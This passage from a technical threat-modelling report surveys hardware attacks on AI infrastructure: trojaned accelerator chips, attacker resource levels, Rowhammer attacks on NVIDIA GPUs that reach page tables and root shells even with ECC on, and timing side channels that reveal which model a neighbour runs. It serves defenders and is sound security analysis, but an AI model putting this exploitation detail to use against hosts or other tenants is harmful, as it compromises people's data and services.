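where the increase Δ*V* depends on how long the transistor has spent under stress. That is roughly the time in use multiplied by the probability that the input is 0. A transistor with a higher threshold switches more slowly. By choosing the wiring, the supplier concentrates the wear on transistors that already limit the chip's speed. Eventually some signals arrive after the clock tick, and the multiplier produces wrong results.

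In Heidary and Joardar's threat model, one company designs the chip and tests it before sale, while a foundry or a seller of circuit designs tampers with it. The tests don't reveal the tampering because the chip works correctly when new, and the tampering has no trigger and adds almost no area.

The damage estimates come from circuit simulations and models of aging, not from chips that have run for years. After four simulated years, the average loss of accuracy was 51% for convolutional networks (which mostly process images), 26% for graph networks and 14% for transformers (the type behind language models). This happened even though the simulated chip had some spare time in each clock cycle to allow for aging.

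The attacker can't choose the day the errors begin or whose model they affect, since every chip with the altered wiring wears out. This makes the attack better suited to ruining a manufacturer's reputation, one of the motives Heidary and Joardar suggest, than to harming a particular customer. The errors also build up gradually. An operator who regularly runs calculations with known answers, as some already do to find silent data corruption, would have a good chance of noticing them.

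### Evidence outside the laboratory

The best public evidence that trojans work in manufactured chips comes from Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) in Estonia. According to TalTech, its researchers had a chip made with four trojans in an encryption circuit, then used ordinary laboratory equipment to confirm that all four leaked data through the chip's power consumption. The project took over a year, but SoS-VO's *The Threat of Hardware Trojan Horses Is Bigger Than We Have Thought* reports that once the researchers had a method, changing the layout took little more than an hour with everyday circuit-design software. The attacker they had in mind was a single rogue engineer at a foundry.

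The experiment shows that such an engineer could do the work, but it is weaker evidence about attacks on AI accelerators. The target circuit covered less than a tenth of a square millimeter and held a short encryption key. Leaking a few bits at a time is enough to steal a key, but not a trillion weights. Someone also has to be near the chip to measure its power consumption, so the supplier would need an accomplice with physical access or a trojan that sends the data out by another route.

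John Hallman of the chip-design software company Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering for *Chip Backdoors* that nobody has publicly documented a malicious implant in a chip that reached customers. Most reports of hardware backdoors have ended in accusations and denials. Hallman added that hardware companies are much more secretive than software companies, so the lack of public cases doesn't prove that there are none. National-security experts interviewed for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) said the public never learned about the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that the experts knew of. This supports Hallman's caution, although the experts were discussing state attacks in general rather than trojans.

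Guo and Tomlinson say that attackers, including states, already target accelerators and servers to install backdoors. They name no hardware incidents, though they do name some in the software supply chain, such as a malicious component that attackers slipped into the installation of the AI framework PyTorch in December 2022.

Detection tools offer limited reassurance. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) reports that representative machine-learning detectors missed trojan-like patterns hidden in circuit designs as large as those in commercial chips. The public benchmarks for such detectors use much smaller circuits. The patterns came from the researchers' own generator and the test covered one family of detectors, so other methods may do better. Attestation doesn't help much either, because a chip with a malicious circuit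 can still sign a truthful report about its firmware.

Whether to include suppliers in a threat model depends mainly on who the attacker is. According to New Electronics' *Trojans aren't restricted to the software domain*, hardware trojans are probably out of reach for most cybercriminals, who have easier options, while states have the skills and access but may find it simpler to work with the manufacturer. A company that mostly fears extortion can reasonably exclude trojans, but a government that buys accelerators from a rival's factories can't.

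### Five levels of resources

RAND defined five levels of operational capacity (OC) to describe what attackers can spend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same definitions in their later report.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they already have | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
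| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure for attacks | Criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC3 (insiders) | Usually one, with less skill and money | Varies | Much less | Access to the organization | Disgruntled employees |
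| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Many state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public research | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The levels describe operations rather than organizations. A state that could spend $1 billion on a target may decide that the target is worth only $10 million. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

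The budget covers only the operation itself, so comparing it with the full cost of developing an attack can be misleading. RAND gives the example of a browser vulnerability that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it again for far less. Similarly, an agency whose laboratory already has the equipment to open chips pays mainly for samples and staff time.

RAND ranks attackers on a single scale that combines funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. Each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification. Insiders fit the scale poorly because a senior researcher with no budget may have access that ten outside professionals lack. RAND places both at the same level, OC3, because defending against each takes a comparable investment, although the defensive measures differ.

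For hardware attacks, it is better to record access separately from the OC scale, as the attacker's position, so that the OC level covers only people, time, money and infrastructure. RAND's analysis covers only weight theft, so its estimates of how feasible particular attacks are do not necessarily apply to an attacker who wants to corrupt results or stop a service.

### Combining position and resources

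Neither an attacker's position nor its resources determines the other. A hobbyist at OC1 can buy a used smart camera for well under $1,000 and become a device holder. An intelligence agency at OC5 may start with only an account on a chatbot, if the company that runs it guards its servers well. Until the agency's 1,000 experts gain access to those servers, they can't probe a memory bus and can do only what other customers can, though on a larger scale.

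The rogue engineer in the Tallinn experiment is a more extreme case. The attack needs only an hour's work with ordinary software, which is within the means of OC1, but the engineer works at the foundry and can alter the chip. RAND's OC3 includes insiders at the AI company, whereas this engineer works for a supplier to the company's supplier. A threat model that lists only "OC3 and below" would therefore be unclear about whether it covers the engineer.

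The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought hardware supply-chain attacks were much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because such attacks need physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence.

An attacker's resources still matter once the position is fixed. Two attackers might each hold the same model of edge device, with encrypted external memory. The OC1 attacker may give up after failing to read the memory, while the OC4 attacker can buy 50 more devices, open them and spend a year looking for the key. A claim that the device "resists physical attack" could therefore be true for the OC1 attacker but false for the OC4 attacker.

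### How attackers move between positions

Attackers often move from their starting position. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real campaigns typically combine several techniques, and that one step may serve only to reach a better position.

A query-only user may be able to run code on the server if a prompt exploits a flaw in the software that processes it. A co-tenant may escape from a virtual machine and take over the host, as in Lin and colleagues' Rowhammer attack, which went through the GPU.

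Attackers can also enter a server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor on the motherboard that lets administrators monitor and restart the server remotely, even when its operating system isn't running. The BMC can install firmware and control how the server starts. Guo and Tomlinson report vulnerabilities that let attackers take over a BMC remotely and move from there to the host. They also warn that customers who rent an entire physical server have full access to it, which makes it feasible to plant code in the firmware that starts it. Such code can survive a new operating system and even a new disk. If the provider doesn't check the firmware between rentals, a former customer could control the next customer's host software.

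Physical access can turn into remote access. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into, so an intruder with one minute beside a server could gain lasting access to its software. Attackers can also use money to gain access. RAND's list of techniques includes bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired.

An attacker might buy the same model of accelerator that a data center uses, study it at leisure, and then attack the data center's accelerator as a co-tenant. The threat model should state the attacker's position relative to the victim's chip, so this attacker is a co-tenant, not a device holder. The purchased accelerator should be listed under the attacker's abilities.

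Attackers can move from one position to another, so a claim about an attack's success is hard to interpret without knowing where the attacker started. Suppose a co-tenant has a 20% chance of taking over the host, and someone who controls the host has a 50% chance of copying the weights. The attack then succeeds 10% of the time for an attacker who starts as a co-tenant and 50% of the time for one who starts with control of the host. Two papers could report these figures for the same server without contradicting each other.

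Whether an attack matters can also depend on where the attacker starts. A side channel that reveals a model's weights only to someone who already controls the host software adds little on an ordinary server, because that person can copy the weights from memory. On a server with confidential computing, the same side channel could defeat the main protection, which is meant to keep the host software from reading the weights.

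A threat model can record all this in a few lines. For a company that rents GPUs on shared servers without confidential computing, it might read:

- Starting position: co-tenant on the same server.
- Resources: OC3, excluding insiders.
- Positions the attacker may reach: control of the host software.
- Excluded positions: physical access to the server, and supplier.
- Reason for the exclusions: the cloud provider is responsible for site security and for buying the hardware.

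The last line is there because an excluded attacker still exists. If the provider's contract doesn't cover who may enter the building or where the servers come from, nobody has taken responsibility for attackers who use those routes, and the company should either change the contract or put those attackers back into the threat model.

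## Shared GPUs: attackers who run code and corrupt memory

Rowhammer is one of the best-documented ways for a co-tenant to move from a GPU to the host. The attacker only needs permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU, which anyone renting part of a card has, as does a student with an account on a university workstation. As of July 2025, published attacks let this attacker ruin someone else's model. By August 2026, published attacks could take over the whole machine, in one case with error correction switched on.

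### Five attacks in just over a year

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), at the University of Toronto, carried out the first attack, GPUHammer, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Using ordinary user-level code, they flipped bits in every memory bank they tested (a bank is a block of rows that share one set of read circuits). One flip cut the image classifier's accuracy from 80% to about 0.1%. The attacker and the victim took turns on the card, but the victim's weights stayed in memory during the attacker's turn.

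GPUHammer produced only about two flips per bank because GDDR6 has a defense against such attacks. The memory samples the rows that programs activate most often and refreshes their neighbors before they lose too much charge. It can track only a few rows at once, so attackers overload this tracking by activating many decoy rows along with the "aggressor" rows next to the victim's data. GPUHammer spent most of its time on decoys because it activated each one as often as the aggressor.

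Three more attacks were public by early April 2026. GDDRHammer hammered the rows on both sides of the victim row and got far more bit flips than GPUHammer, while GeForge and GPUBreach got only slightly more. All three used the flips to corrupt page tables instead of model weights, which gave the attacker control of the GPU's memory and then of the host. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that GPUBreach, unlike the other two, worked even with the IOMMU enabled.

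The fifth attack, GPUThor, came from the Toronto group in August 2026. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found out how often the memory's defense acts and how the GPU merges repeated requests. This let them activate aggressor rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer without triggering the defense. The flip rate on their most vulnerable card approached the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the best attacks reach on CPU memory.

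| Attack | Cards | Memory | Flips per GB | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, July 2025 | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 16 | Off | Irrelevant, as the attack stays on the GPU | Ruined model accuracy |
| GDDRHammer, April 2026 | RTX A6000 and others | GDDR6 | 758 on the A6000 | Off | Off | Control of the GPU's and host's memory |
| GeForge, April 2026 | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | 18 on the A6000 | Off | Off | Control of the host |
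| GPUBreach, April 2026 | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 45 | Off | On | Root shell on the host |
| GPUThor, August 2026 | RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | 72,768 | Off | On | Control of GPU memory |
| | RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | 75,024 | Off | On | Control of GPU memory |
| | RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | 377,552 | Off | On | Control of GPU memory |
| | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 114,488 | Off | On | Control of GPU memory |
| GPUThor with ECC, silent corruption | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Not reported | On | On | Root shell on the host |
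| GPUThor with ECC, uncorrectable errors | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Not reported | On | Off | Root access on the host |

A root shell is a command line with full administrator rights.

The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. Lin and colleagues also ran a fairer test, using GPUHammer's patterns on all four of their own cards. In that test, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips on the A5000 (94,389 against 658) and 2,602 times as many on the A6000 (57,247 against 22). The group extrapolated its per-gigabyte figures from only four banks per card, which total between a quarter and half a gigabyte.

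Even the smaller ratios make a large practical difference. Finding a usable flip on the A6000 and taking control of the page tables took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's patterns and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

### How one flipped bit opens the rest of the memory

Each program on a GPU uses its own virtual addresses, and a page table translates them into physical locations in memory. Each table entry contains the number of a physical page, which the GPU looks up whenever the program reads or writes, so a program can't normally reach a page its table doesn't list. However, NVIDIA GPUs keep the page tables in the same memory as programs' data, where Rowhammer can flip bits in them.

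A flipped bit in the page number makes the entry point somewhere else, and how far away depends on which bit flips. In their GPUBreach experiments, Lin and colleagues found 34 flips in six banks, nine of which were in useful positions. Those nine shifted the address by between 16 MB and 32 GB.

The attacker can now access one wrong page, which might be empty or belong to another user. If that page holds another page table, the attacker's program can write any physical address into the table as if it were ordinary data, then read or change what is stored at that address. This gives the attacker full access to the GPU's memory without more hammering, even though they could barely control the original fault.

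The attacker has to influence where the driver puts page tables. The driver first places them well away from users' data, but Lin and colleagues found that once this area is full, it puts new tables among the data. The group needed about three hours of hammering to find each usable bit flip, and then 17 seconds on average to take over the GPU's memory. They suggest that NVIDIA could block this method by always keeping page tables apart from users' data.

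With this access, they recovered a complete secret key from a cryptographic library in 44 of 1,000 trials, although each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. Model weights are a much easier target because they remain in memory, and they also copied the weights of a running language model.

The group also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that many AI programs use for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights for tampering would not detect the attack, because it leaves them intact, but running a few inputs with known answers would reveal it.

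### From the GPU to the host

A page-table entry on an NVIDIA GPU records whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who can edit entries can change this field and use the GPU to read and write host memory. If the IOMMU is off, the attacker can reach all of the host's memory, which is how GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the machine.

Even with the IOMMU on, the GPU can write to the buffers it uses to exchange messages with its driver. The driver runs on the CPU with full system privileges. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from these buffers without checking them, presumably because only trusted parts of the GPU were supposed to write there.

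GPUBreach changed one such value, the length of a message, so the driver copied more data than its buffer could hold and overwrote the pointers stored next to it. The attacker could then use those pointers to make the driver write small amounts of data anywhere in the operating system's memory, including the record of which user was running the attacker's program. The attacker changed that record to the administrator's user ID and got a root shell. The GPU needed a reset afterward, but the host kept running normally.

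The IOMMU worked as designed, but the driver had a weakness. NVIDIA could therefore close this route in software by checking everything the GPU writes, even on cards whose memory remains vulnerable. The attack also assumes that the attacker already knows where certain data sits in the operating system's memory, and modern systems randomize those locations. Lin and colleagues did not demonstrate how to find them, but they cite earlier attacks that did.

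### Why more flips defeat ECC

All four attacks before GPUThor needed ECC to be off. They flipped so few bits that two flips almost never fell in the same block, so ECC could correct each flip.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this protection weakens as flips increase. If *n* flips land at random among *N* blocks, about *n*²/2*N* blocks should have two flips. Lin and colleagues infer that NVIDIA's ECC works on 16-byte blocks, so a 128 MB bank of an A6000 holds about 8.4 million of them. The expected number of double flips per bank is about 0.0000002 with GPUHammer's two flips and about 12 with GPUThor's 14,311. The group found an average of 13 per bank with ECC off. A roughly 7,000-fold increase in flips should therefore increase double flips about 50 million-fold.

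A double flip causes an uncorrectable error, which the card detects. A triple flip is worse because the ECC can misidentify it as a single flip elsewhere in the block. The ECC then flips a fourth bit that was correct, and the program continues with corrupted data. With ECC off, the group found two triple flips, both on the A5000.

The researchers could test ECC itself only on the A6000, which they had in their laboratory. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported that a day of hammering on one bank caused 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The researchers' paper, published at the ACM's computer security conference CCS in November 2026, reports 94 uncorrectable errors, roughly one per hour of hammering, and one silent corruption across four banks.

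Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. At the cited average repair time of 0.3 hours for a cloud server, an attacker who causes an error after every 1.02 hours of hammering keeps the server down for 0.3/1.32, or about 23% of the time. Anyone who can run code on such a card can therefore cause a serious outage without tampering with page tables. The operator can also lose the card to repeated errors. It has eight spare rows per bank to replace damaged ones, and it qualified as defective after the ninth error, which took less than 18 hours of hammering.

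The errors can also give the attacker control of the host. After detecting an uncorrectable error, the A6000 keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds, during which a corrupted page-table entry still works. With the IOMMU off, the attacker needs less than one millisecond to gain administrator rights. With it on, the attacker would need the longer GPUBreach method, which the researchers did not fit into the 10 milliseconds. The silent corruption had no time limit because the card did not detect it. That one fault gave the researchers a root shell with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

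One silent corruption in four banks suggests about 100 across the card's 384 banks, but the sample is so small that the true number could be several times higher or lower. The attack also requires the faults to fall in the right part of a page-table entry. The researchers needed about four days to find usable combinations of flips without crashing the card, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

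The attacker in this experiment was also alone on the card, and the attack relied on the predictable order in which a GPU with one user allocates memory. The researchers showed that a user of an A6000 with ECC can take over the machine. They did not test whether a co-tenant can read a neighbor's data while both are using the card. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that a co-tenant could, given more time.

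### What the press got wrong

The GPUThor paper reports root access with error correction (ECC) enabled on only one of the four cards, the A6000, as The Hacker News correctly wrote. The researchers rented the other three, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on, and they took control of the page tables on those cards with ECC off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly said that the attack yielded a root shell on all four cards with ECC enabled.

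By contrast, Enoch Root (2026), writing for the security company Kaspersky, called the attack "partially effective" and largely theoretical. That understates the result, because the attack produced a working root shell on a card with the recommended protection on. The assessment is fair in that the attacker needs days of undisturbed access to a particular kind of card.

### Which cards the results cover

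GPUThor's flips come from four workstation cards of one generation, Ampere. Lin and colleagues tried the same method on other cards and found none.

| Memory and generation | Cards tested with GPUThor | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere workstation cards | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Yes |
| GDDR6, other Ampere cards | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10 | None |
| GDDR6, Ada generation | RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4, L40 | None |
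| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None |
| HBM2 | A30 | None |
| HBM3 and HBM3e, as on the H100 and B200 | None tested | Unknown |
| GDDR7 | None tested | Unknown |

The researchers hammered a gigabyte of memory on each card where they found no bit flips, more than on the cards where they succeeded, so they probably didn't just miss a few. But the method depends on the exact timing of the memory's defense, which they had worked out only for the four vulnerable cards. The results don't show whether the other cards have a different defense that someone will eventually learn to avoid, or memory that is more resistant.

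The A10 and the mobile RTX 3080 show that memory type and GPU generation aren't enough to tell whether a card is vulnerable. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card that the GPUThor tests did not include. A company therefore needs a test of the exact model it uses, preferably on its own units, because a manufacturer may buy memory from more than one supplier.

Data-center GPUs with HBM seem safer, but mainly because nobody has published a successful attack on one. Newer memory, including HBM3 and GDDR7, has ECC inside the memory chips themselves, but Lin and colleagues note that Rowhammer has already defeated this kind of ECC in CPU memory. From the A100 onward, NVIDIA's server GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, which makes outages much harder to cause. This containment wouldn't stop silent corruption, because the card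 wouldn't detect an error.

### Who shares a card with strangers

A co-tenant attack also requires a service that puts two customers on the same GPU. Neither the GPUBreach paper nor the GPUThor paper catalogs such services. GPUThor cites Google's time-sharing feature for Kubernetes, software that runs applications in containers (isolated packages that share one operating system). A Kubernetes cluster usually belongs to a single customer, so the people sharing a GPU would normally be that customer's staff or users. They may still be strangers, for example if the customer runs a public service that executes its users' code.

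For a threat model, how a GPU is shared matters more than who provides it. According to Lin and colleagues, GPUBreach works when containers take turns on a card, and also under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs run at the same time. It doesn't work when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, because that arrangement disables a memory feature the attack needs. It is unknown whether the attack works under Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a card into hardware partitions, or in confidential computing mode.

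Many cloud customers rent an entire card and use it from their own virtual machine. No other customer shares the card, and the GPU's driver usually runs inside that virtual machine. A customer who uses GPUBreach to become administrator there gains nothing, because they already have those rights. To reach the provider's host or other customers, they would also have to escape from the virtual machine. None of the GPUThor or GPUBreach experiments included such an escape.

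The risk is greater where many people run programs directly on one operating system, as on university clusters. Even if users take turns on the GPU, an attacker with a root shell can leave behind software that spies on the next user. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, told its members to start with shared systems, machines with GDDR6 cards, and machines whose users can run any GPU program.

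Customers can't always enable ECC themselves. The provider of the three cards rented for GPUThor offered no way to do it. A customer in that position has to ask the provider to enable ECC or rent a different card.

### NVIDIA's notices and the researchers' replies

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer with a security notice, which IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* dates to July 9, 2025. NVIDIA recommended enabling ECC. According to The Hacker News, it said that ECC had been off in the experiment and that the researchers had shown that turning it on "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". Hellstrom (2025), in *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards*, suggested moving to Hopper or Blackwell cards, whose memory has built-in ECC on by default.

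NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC was sound when the company gave it, because at two flips per bank ECC had few errors to correct. The Toronto group agreed that ECC stopped GPUHammer. But by April 2026, in the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues warned that it might not be enough, citing attacks on CPU memory that had caused three or more flips in a block. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. The group had also informed Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Google paid a $600 bounty.

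The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on April 29, 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until August 25. The Next Web dates NVIDIA's second notice to August 21. According to OSG's summary, the notice still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as a complete solution. It also advises operators to enable the IOMMU and check that it works, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares their GPUs. NVIDIA recommends its data-center products for systems that need stronger assurance, and says a driver update alone can't fully fix the problem.

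In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues call ECC "an insecure mitigation for GPUs". They favor stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is activated, but owners can't add either to a card they already have. The Hacker News reports that, for existing cards, the researchers advise against sharing a GPU between customers and recommend restricting untrusted GPU programs.

The two sides differ most on the IOMMU. According to OSG's summary of NVIDIA's notice, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is true of the uncorrectable errors, which gave the researchers root access only with the IOMMU off, but they used silent corruption to get a root shell with it on. An operator should enable the IOMMU, since it removes the easier and more common of the two routes, but shouldn't record it as proof that a GPU program can't reach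 the host.

Monitoring is probably the most useful item on NVIDIA's list, because an attacker has to hammer for days to find rare multi-bit flips. Along the way, the hammering causes many single-bit flips, which ECC corrects and counts. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an operator should react to a sudden rise rather than wait for a large total.

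### Giving assumptions a review date

In April 2026, a company's threat model could have correctly stated that ECC was on and that no published Rowhammer attack on GPUs worked against it. By the end of August, at least one published attack did, although nothing on the company's servers had changed.

The problem with "ECC is on" is that it combines a fact about a setting with a prediction about attackers. An operator can check the setting in seconds. The prediction rests on how many flips researchers could produce at the time, and that number rose thousands of times in 13 months. A threat model should record the two separately and say what evidence the prediction depends on. For a university with shared RTX A6000 workstations, the entry might read:

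- Setting: ECC and the IOMMU are on. Checked in December 2026.
- Assumption: a user can crash the GPU, but is unlikely to take over the host without several days of hammering.
- Evidence: GPUThor, tested on this model with ECC on.
- If the assumption fails: any user can read and change everyone's data on that machine.
- Review: June 2027, or sooner if NVIDIA changes its notice or someone publishes a faster attack.

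A review date doesn't protect against attacks that only a few people know about. For almost four months, from April 29 to August 25, the researchers and NVIDIA knew that ECC could fail, while customers still relied on the 2025 notice. Attackers could have found the same method and told nobody. The university should therefore keep its most sensitive work off the shared machines, regardless of the latest notice.

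The evidence line also affects which attackers the university needs to consider. Specialists needed months of reverse engineering to develop GPUThor, but the Toronto group has published the code for GPUBreach and said it would release GPUThor's too. Someone with modest skills could then repeat the published attack on a vulnerable card, so an entry that once excluded everyone below OC3 would need to include OC1 and OC2.

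## Leaks between tenants and attackers who only send queries

A co-tenant can also learn about a neighbor without corrupting anything, by timing a small program while both use the GPU. The timings show when the victim was busy and for how long, but not the victim's data. To interpret them, the attacker first runs a list of likely programs, records the pattern each one produces and trains a classifier on the recordings. The classifier then picks the program whose pattern best matches the victim's. Most accuracy figures for these attacks therefore measure how often the attacker picks the right program from a list prepared in advance.

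### Taking turns on one GPU

By default, programs from different customers take turns, called time slices, on an NVIDIA GPU. Kim, Lim and colleagues found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that NVIDIA limits how long a slice can last. Their attacker launches a program that does nothing for slightly longer than one slice. The GPU has to interrupt this program, give the victim a turn and then return to finish it, so the extra delay shows how long the victim's turn lasted. Thousands of these measurements give a picture of the victim's workload.

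On three GeForce gaming cards, the attack identified which of 20 image-recognition models a victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%. (F1 combines the share of the attack's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Guessing would score about 5%.) It worked almost as well when the victim used training images that the attacker had not profiled. The score fell to 86% when other programs put a steady load on the GPU, and to 50% in the worst case, when that load had changed since the attacker's preparation.

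An older attack, Leaky DNN, recovered more. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, it worked out layer dimensions from delays that occurred when the GPU switched between programs. *Time Will Tell* (2024) explains that the attacker read these delays from a performance profiler and slowed the victim down to get more readings. Ordinary users typically can't access that profiler today, whereas Kim and colleagues' attack needs no special permissions.

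*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used the same timing method on an A100, a data-center GPU, to learn whether an AI agent had hidden instructions to ask for approval before consequential actions or to go ahead without it. The instructions affected which experts (specialized parts of the model) handled each token, and so how long the GPU was busy. The attack picked the right one of these two known settings 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

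The attack was tested under strict conditions, with the attacker knowing the model, both settings and the task, and no third customer using that part of the GPU. The attacker's measurements also raised the victim's typical response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice.

### Hardware partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a data-center GPU into up to seven instances. Each has its own compute units, memory channels and share of the cache, so customers can work at the same time. Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed in *Behind Bars* that a program in one instance can't push another's data out of the cache. However, they found that memory barriers, which keep memory operations in the right order, affect the whole GPU. A barrier in one instance slows a certain kind of memory read in another by about 0.7%.

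On an H100, the GPU issues such a barrier whenever a program launches a kernel (a single task for the GPU). Language models launch kernels constantly. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, launches about 19,000 to produce one answer. An attacker in another instance can therefore track the timing of the victim model's kernel launches.

The attack identified which of 20 language models was running from three-second recordings, with an F1 score of 94.3%. It also revealed the length of GPT-Neo's answers, because kernel launches become more frequent once the model starts generating output. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker got the exact token count right 97.4% of the time. The researchers assumed a fixed batch size, such as one request at a time. A busy service that processes many users' requests together would make the pattern less clear.

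The attack also works on the H200, but not on the older A30 and A100, where launching a kernel doesn't trigger a barrier. The newer version of MIG therefore leaks more in this respect, even though NVIDIA designed it to support confidential computing. The researchers couldn't test MIG and confidential computing together because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary driver.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found a different leak on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory and moves frequently used pages into GPU memory. All MIG instances share the counters and the driver that moves the pages. An attacker can cause their own pages to be moved and time the moves to detect when a neighbor is keeping the driver busy.

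This attack identified which of 20 language models was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. The attack also recognized programs that ran only on the CPU.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it didn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since it reveals a model's name but not its weights. But a customer who wants to hide which model they run, or how heavily they use it, shouldn't rely on MIG.

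### GPUs joined by NVLink

Traffic on a shared NVLink connection can also slow other traffic. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev (2025) used this slowdown to distinguish 18 scientific and deep learning applications within one virtual machine. They also found leakage between virtual machines on Google Cloud, where they identified, with an F1 score above 88%, which 3D character a victim was rendering in the graphics program Blender. This result is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement about untrusted customers, unless the statement applies only to the GH200.

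The researchers did not test the third generation of NVLink, which the A100 uses, or NVSwitch, which connects the GPUs in larger servers, so it is unclear whether current AI servers leak in the same way. A customer can avoid the possible leak by renting all the GPUs that share a set of links. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), which describes an earlier attack across GPUs, proposes that operators monitor NVLink traffic for unusual patterns.

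| What customers share | Attack | Hardware | What the attacker learned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A GPU, in turns | Kim and colleagues | GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090 | Which of 20 image models the victim was training | 94% |
| A GPU split by MIG | Gu, Levine and colleagues | H100 | Which of 20 language models was running | 94% |
| A GPU split by MIG | Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 | Which of 20 language models was running | 94%, or 72% across providers |
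| NVLink | Zhang and colleagues | GPUs on Google Cloud | Which 3D character the victim was rendering | Over 88% |

Some of these papers also report a speed, such as 70 kilobits per second for NVBleed. This is the speed of a covert channel, in which a program on the victim's side deliberately sends data to the attacker, not the rate at which an ordinary victim leaks data. It matters if the victim has installed malicious software that can't reach the internet, because at that speed the software could send the attacker a 6 kB prompt in under a second.

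Customers who rent a whole GPU avoid most of these attacks. Gu and colleagues point out in their study of confidential computing that published attacks on GPU hardware typically assume the attacker and victim share an environment with direct access to the GPU.

### Leaks of actual text

On Apple's chips, an app can learn words from a conversation with a language model running on the same computer. The attacker is therefore another program on the victim's machine rather than another customer in a data center. The CPU and GPU share a cache, which the attacker can use to see which parts of memory another program has just used. *SLAC* (2026) used an ordinary CPU program to recover keywords from a model's input with up to 94.8% accuracy and tokens of its output with up to 88.9%, in tests on two small models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium.

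LeftoverLocals, a flaw that Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf disclosed in January 2024, let a program read data that the previous program had left in a GPU's memory, without measuring any timing. Some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear a small, fast memory inside their compute units between programs, and the leftover data was enough to reconstruct a language model's answers. Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm patched some devices, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory. Leaks like this are much easier to fix than timing differences because the manufacturer only has to erase the data.

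### GATEBLEED

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) exploits power gating, a power-saving feature, in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). AMX is a unit for multiplying matrices inside the cores of recent Xeon server CPUs. The chip gradually powers down this unit when it is idle, and powering it back up takes time. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered, but about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles (roughly 10 microseconds) after increasingly long idle periods. These delays don't depend on the numbers in the matrices.

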